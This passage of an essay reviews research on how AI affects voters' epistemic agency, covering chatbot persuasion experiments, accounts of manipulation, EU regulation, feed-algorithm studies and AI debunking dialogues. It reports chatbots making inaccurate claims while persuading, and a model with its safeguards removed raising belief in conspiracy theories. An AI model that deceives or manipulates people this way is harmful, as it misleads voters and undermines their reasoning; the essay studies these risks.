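For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Lin's team also found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of successful persuasion. In every country, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to the truth.

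A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. In an experiment with real money, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for Save the Children increased donations by about 7 pence out of a possible £1, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

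The AI seems to have won because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This may not matter to a campaign, which only needs an opinion to last until polling day. Getting voters to talk to a chatbot at all is a harder problem. These participants had signed up for paid studies, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Voters who skip political ads may be unwilling to talk for that long. None of the experiments measured actual votes.

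### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Someone who changes her mind for a good reason is still exercising her epistemic agency. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic government depends on this kind of persuasion, which Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". The experiments therefore support Coeckelbergh only if the chatbots did something worse than argue well.

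Coeckelbergh doesn't define manipulation in the 2022 paper, though he objects to nudges because they influence people subconsciously. This suggests one test for manipulation, which is whether the influence is *hidden* from the people it affects. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that a system could be completely open about its methods and still manipulate. For example, a man might tell his sister that he is going to make her feel guilty until she lends him money, and then do it. Another test is whether the influence *bypasses reasons*, by working on fear or habit instead of evidence. The brother's behavior counts as manipulation under this test, but an ordinary lie doesn't, because the liar gives reasons, even though they are false.

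*Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief from the Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics in Prague (CETEP), offers a better account. It describes manipulation as "careless influence", in which someone pursues a goal by influencing people without caring whether they get to see the reasons, and disregards truthfulness, transparency and due care. On this account, a message is manipulative if the persuader chose it only because it would work, without caring whether it gave people a good reason.

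Suppose a campaign wants support for a bigger police budget. It shows anxious voters a break-in, and shows sociable ones a street party with a smiling officer in the background. Neither clip contains information about whether the police need more money, and the voters don't know that a personality score decided which one they saw. The ads are manipulative on all three tests, even if they persuade nobody. But using personal data isn't enough to make an ad manipulative. A party that sends its hospital plan to nurses also targets them, but it gives them information they can use.

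An accurate chatbot that argues from evidence looks much better. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the facts were relevant to their choice. But the chatbot gives only one side, with no opposing barrister to reply as there would be in court. And 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is more than most people can weigh. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell whether each claim in their 2026 experiments added a little, whether more claims made it likelier that one would persuade people, or whether people took a long list as the sign of a strong case. If it was the last, a chatbot could bypass people's reasoning even if everything it said was true.

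Now suppose that the chatbot is equally persuasive but its facts are false. The voter is misled even though she reasons just as carefully as before and nothing bypasses her reasoning. The test of careless influence explains what is wrong here better than the other two. A developer who selects replies by how far they shift opinion has no reason to notice whether they are true, so the voter can be deceived without anyone intending to lie.

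People find it hard to tell an accurate conversation with a chatbot from an inaccurate one. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A voter who hears the truth from such a system is therefore lucky, rather like the driver who happens to look at the one real barn. The strict version of the test would count even a chatbot that made only true claims as manipulative if its makers had optimised it for persuasion and never checked its facts.

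These voters still have some control over their beliefs, since they can look up a claim afterwards or ask another chatbot for the opposing case. Most of the effect also fades within months, although voters may be forgetting rather than reconsidering. The experiments show that AI can make it harder to judge an argument while it is going on. They offer much less support for the older fear that a machine could target each voter's particular weaknesses.

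### What the law covers

Coeckelbergh ends the 2022 paper by calling for regulation, because companies that profit from these effects are unlikely to restrain themselves. The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, restricts much of what Cambridge Analytica did. Advertisers must label political ads and name the sponsor. They may target people online only with data collected from those people, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. This rules out using data harvested from a quiz-taker's friends. Advertisers also may not profile anyone using sensitive data such as political opinions. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in response. But the regulation covers only advertising, so it would not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot that answers a voter's question without acting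 for a sponsor.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, also requires online platforms to label ads and tell users why they are seeing them. The largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, undergo yearly independent audits, offer at least one recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. CETEP finds the enforcement weak. Audits examine a recommendation system at one moment, although the system keeps changing, and some platforms have delayed or blocked researchers' access.

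The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing manipulation itself. It entered into force in August 2024, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A personality-targeted ad might fall under the ban if it were effective enough, but the accurate chatbot almost certainly wouldn't. The inaccurate chatbot is a difficult case because a regulator would have to show that it used a deceptive technique rather than just making mistakes, and that a changed opinion about a candidate led to significant harm. CETEP objects that manipulation can also build up through the routine design of systems that optimise for engagement, even if no single output is manipulative.

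The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only states that ratify it, and only once enough have done so for it to take effect. Those states must adopt measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including people's ability to "freely form opinions". No other treaty clause is so close to Coeckelbergh's concern, but the convention lets states choose the measures and gives them considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies.

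Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, has proposed recognising epistemic rights as a fourth generation of human rights. They would protect what he calls "epistemic actorhood", which covers people both as knowers and as those whom others know things about. Coeckelbergh takes up the idea and suggests that the right to education could include training in how to reflect on one's beliefs and confront other people's views online. Epistemic rights are still only a proposal and have no legal force of their own. It is also unclear whom a voter would sue if a chatbot had talked her out of a sound opinion.

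The Prague brief, dated 9 July 2026, is more modest. Coeckelbergh is not among its nine authors, but their concept of cognitive agency is very close to his epistemic agency. They want to amend existing EU law, partly because they think the current push to simplify regulation makes new frameworks unlikely. They want regulators to treat the damage synthetic content does to the information environment as a systemic risk, and they want the legal definition of manipulation to include careless influence. They also want more teaching about AI and evidence, and stronger access rights for researchers. A second brief is to cover the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission has promised to propose by the end of 2026.

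Careless influence would be a very broad legal standard, because many human campaigners choose slogans for their effect without asking whether they give anyone a good reason. CETEP doesn't explain how a regulator would prove carelessness, but the experiments suggest that, for chatbots, the regulator could compare a model's accuracy before and after its developer trains it to persuade. A developer who saw accuracy fall and released the model anyway could hardly claim to have taken due care. Regulators would need access to both versions.

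## Claire's racist belief: filtered feeds and misleading correlations

AI can affect what a voter believes even when nobody is trying to persuade her. Coeckelbergh illustrates this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up among white supremacists and came to believe that white people like her are superior to others. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. Can she drop the belief, or at least stop relying on it when deciding how to treat people?

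Bondy's version involves no technology. Coeckelbergh adds search and recommender algorithms that lead Claire to other white supremacists, and AI that shows her that white people tend to be more successful in her society. He suspects that this correlation, which is true, will play an important part in stopping her from changing her mind.

In Coeckelbergh's 2025 paper on epistemic agency, Claire wants to be rid of her racist belief. It is part of the story she tells about herself, and she would like to be a different kind of person. Nothing prevents her from giving it up, but she would have to find better evidence, whereas holding on to it takes no effort; in Coeckelbergh's words, "keeping the belief is the cheaper option."

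### Free to change her mind

Coeckelbergh compares Claire with a nudged shopper. He grants that both keep what Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom, because nobody interferes with their choices, but he thinks they lose some of their autonomy.

The comparison with nudging explains how someone can be free and hindered at once, but the two cases differ. Someone designs a nudge, whereas Claire's feed could keep her racist without anyone having designed it to. A shopper who has decided against chocolate can walk past it, but Claire may still have her belief after deciding against it, because she can't drop a belief just by deciding to. This limit makes her surroundings more important than the shopper's, and it is why Coeckelbergh calls his position only "medium voluntarist".

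Coeckelbergh also needs to say what "more difficult" is being compared with. If Claire had grown up in the same family in 1960, with one local newspaper and no internet, she might never have come across the evidence against her belief. Coeckelbergh grants that closed communities created bubbles long before AI. His claim is more plausible if he compares Claire's feed with a similar feed that no algorithm has ranked. Researchers have now made that comparison with real users.

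### Voices she doesn't hear and voices she doesn't trust

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew the distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. More exposure to other views could burst a bubble, but it may do nothing to an echo chamber, whose members already have a reason to dismiss those views.

Claire's childhood sounds like an echo chamber, but by the time the thought experiment starts, she has listened to outside science and believed it, so she has already lost the distrust that an echo chamber creates. The algorithms can still keep her in a bubble. Her relatives are in a different position, and Coeckelbergh concedes that teaching them to use more varied sources may not work.

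His argument still depends on bubbles existing and having an effect, which Dubois and Blank's work puts in some doubt. On Facebook, at least, mild bubbles were common but extreme ones were not. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups with similar politics and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. Only about 7% of what the median user saw concerned politics.

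### What happens when researchers change the feed

Nyhan and colleagues then reduced the share of like-minded content in the feeds of some of their 23,377 volunteers from about 54% to 36% for three months around the 2020 election. This had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. However, most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources, so these volunteers didn't see much more content from the other side.

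In a companion experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

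Both experiments took something away from people who already used these platforms. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off changed nothing. But among users who had started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the other party stayed the same.

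This is probably because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they began to follow and would still have seen in a chronological feed. This is the best evidence so far for Coeckelbergh's idea that an algorithm can make an opinion easier to acquire than to lose. It is not conclusive, because most people had chosen the feed they started with, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

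The algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone rather than sealing people into bubbles. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed, which drew on accounts they had chosen themselves.

A feed's content may therefore matter more than how one-sided it is. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues 2024, published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension. For a week, the extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people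 who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Roughly three quarters said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which fits the worry about subconscious influence.

These experiments show that feeds can change opinions and feelings, at least on X. None tested whether feeds make it harder for people to give up a belief they want to give up.

### Chatbots that summarise every side

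Many voters now ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) start from Coeckelbergh's concept of epistemic agency and work out how a chatbot should behave to respect voters' epistemic agency. The chatbot should represent a party's position accurately, describe it without praise or blame, and express no more certainty than the evidence allows.

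Researchers asked three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch national elections. They gave the models passages based on official voting guides, but sometimes removed the relevant evidence, made it vague or contradicted it. On the German questions, the models averaged 97% when the evidence was clear, 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages disagreed. When passages disagreed, GPT and Qwen often followed the first one, though this did not happen again in the Dutch test.

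The models hardly ever took sides, but they toned down strong language, most of all the far-right AfD's. A voter who relied on such summaries would hear from every party but might still miss how far apart they are. Nguyen's categories don't cover this, because the summaries leave out no party and nobody has taught her to distrust any of them.

Some of the failures look less serious from a voter's perspective. When the evidence was missing, Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged this but answered from memory anyway. Of these answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Peters and colleagues still count them against the models, partly because parties change their positions after a model's training ends. Other language models graded all the answers without human checks, and no voters took part, so the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs.

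### Two meanings of "statistical"

The other obstacle Coeckelbergh identifies for Claire is the statistical default, but he uses "statistical" in two senses. The first refers to how an algorithm selects content. He imagines someone who searches for information about COVID-19 and is led to conspiracy theories because people who search for the topic also tend to believe them. The second refers to the content itself, as when a government floods people with pandemic figures or Claire reads that white people are more successful.

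The COVID search is a poor example of correlations replacing causal explanations, because a conspiracy theory is itself a causal explanation, though a bad one. The algorithm matched the searcher with the wrong group of people, which is the filtering problem again. The statistical default is a separate threat only if it depends on what people read, and AI's role there is less clear. An official table of incomes by race would show Claire the same gap. Coeckelbergh replies that such figures existed before AI but that AI makes them more readily available, so people stop looking for causes. That could be true, but he offers no measurements to support it.

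The correlation itself is also probably not Claire's problem. If employers in her society prefer white applicants, then skin colour does help to cause success, through the employers' prejudice, but this gives her no reason to think white people are superior. Knowing about a causal link wouldn't help her unless she also knew what kind of link it was.

Claire wrongly infers a gap in ability from a gap in success, and then a difference in worth from the gap in ability. Better statistics could expose the first mistake, for example from studies that compare people from equally wealthy families or send employers identical applications under different names. No data could justify the second inference, because how well people do in life doesn't settle how much they matter. Coeckelbergh comes close to this point when he suggests that Claire would find it easier to drop her belief if she let the moral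 belief that racism is wrong influence her.

A more modest version of his claim still holds. When Claire sees a figure without an explanation, she supplies the one she grew up with, while someone with a different upbringing might see the same figure as a sign of discrimination. A system that gives people numbers without explaining them would then help preserve whatever they already believe. But people can ask a chatbot questions about the numbers, which they can't do with a table.

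### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Experiments in which AI argues against people's false beliefs come closest to testing Claire's case. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes. Belief fell by around 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Even people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world became somewhat less convinced.

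Antisemitic conspiracy theories are closer to Claire's racism than theories about the moon landing are. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 American adults in January 2025 who endorsed at least one such theory. Some believed in the Great Replacement, a supposed plot to replace white Christians. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced confidence in the chosen theory by 13 points out of 100 more than a chat about working from home did. Simply telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory reduced their confidence much less.

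That last comparison matters for Claire because she has *learned* that science doesn't support her belief but may never have examined her own reasons one by one. Of the claims participants made in support of the Great Replacement, 60% were each made by only one person, so a standard leaflet would have missed most of them.

The dialogues weakened these beliefs without removing them. Average confidence in the debunking group was 82 before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 a month later, so the typical participant still believed the theory. The most prejudiced participants changed less. Attitudes towards Jews did not improve overall, but among the 266 participants who had started out unfavourable, they improved by about 7 points more than in the control group. It is less certain that this improvement lasted. Claire has an advantage over these participants because she already wants to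 change. But her belief is partly about people's worth, and facts alone may not change that part.

These results count against any general claim that AI makes beliefs harder to revise. They don't show that AI favours the truth, because the researchers had told the models which side to argue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, then had GPT-4o argue for it with half of them and against it with the other half. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions and almost never refused.

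Participants also found the misleading chatbot more informative than the honest one. If a white supremacist group ran a chatbot, Claire might well enjoy talking to it. Still, the risk depends on the chatbot's design. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, but lowered belief almost as much as before. GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. After a follow-up conversation corrected the falsehoods, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

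It is harder to say whether such conversations make people better at revising beliefs on their own. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with AI in the days after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People's belief in their chosen conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points in both cases. Hardly anything was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on facts than in earlier debunking experiments. Instead, it more often asked questions and urged people to wait for evidence.

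Two months later, people who had talked with it about Trump were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no such effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, but those participants scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

### Lessons, virtues and better feeds

Coeckelbergh wants schools to teach statistics and its limits, and to encourage people to doubt, think critically and understand other views. Following Gunn and Lynch, he also wants people to develop epistemic virtues, the habits of a responsible believer. Statistics lessons would address Claire's first mistake well, since she needs to see that a gap in success can have many causes, but he cites no trial showing that such lessons change prejudiced beliefs.

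Chatbots could do some of this teaching, but their makers would have to design them for it. In the debunking experiments, researchers instructed the model to correct people. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models without such instructions. One test gave the model a paragraph containing a single false claim, with no request to check it. In another, a simulated student asked for guidance but not the answer. Across these and four other kinds of behaviour, the models' support for users' agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers.

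Coeckelbergh also asks for social media algorithms that break up bubbles. Showing people fewer like-minded posts achieved little on Facebook. Moving hostile posts down the feed worked better on X, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop in use of the site. Moving those posts down would make feeds less hostile, but it wouldn't necessarily show Claire new evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but that option may come too late for people who already follow accounts an algorithm recommended.

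Another design supplies the missing viewpoint directly, through conversations with a chatbot that plays a supporter of the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports on such conversations. One of its experiments makes people choose between a political conversation and the unpleasant exercise of thinking about their own death, to measure how much more willing they are to talk to an AI opponent than a human one. Another tests whether talking to the chatbot makes people more willing to talk to a real opponent afterwards.

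All of these tools need willing users. Rabb and colleagues have put their chatbot online as DebunkBot, where anyone can argue with it. Claire might try it, since she already doubts her belief. Her relatives might see it as part of the plot, and the researchers worry that such suspicion could strengthen belief in a theory. They suggest being open about the chatbot's purpose and instructions, but have not yet tested whether that is enough.
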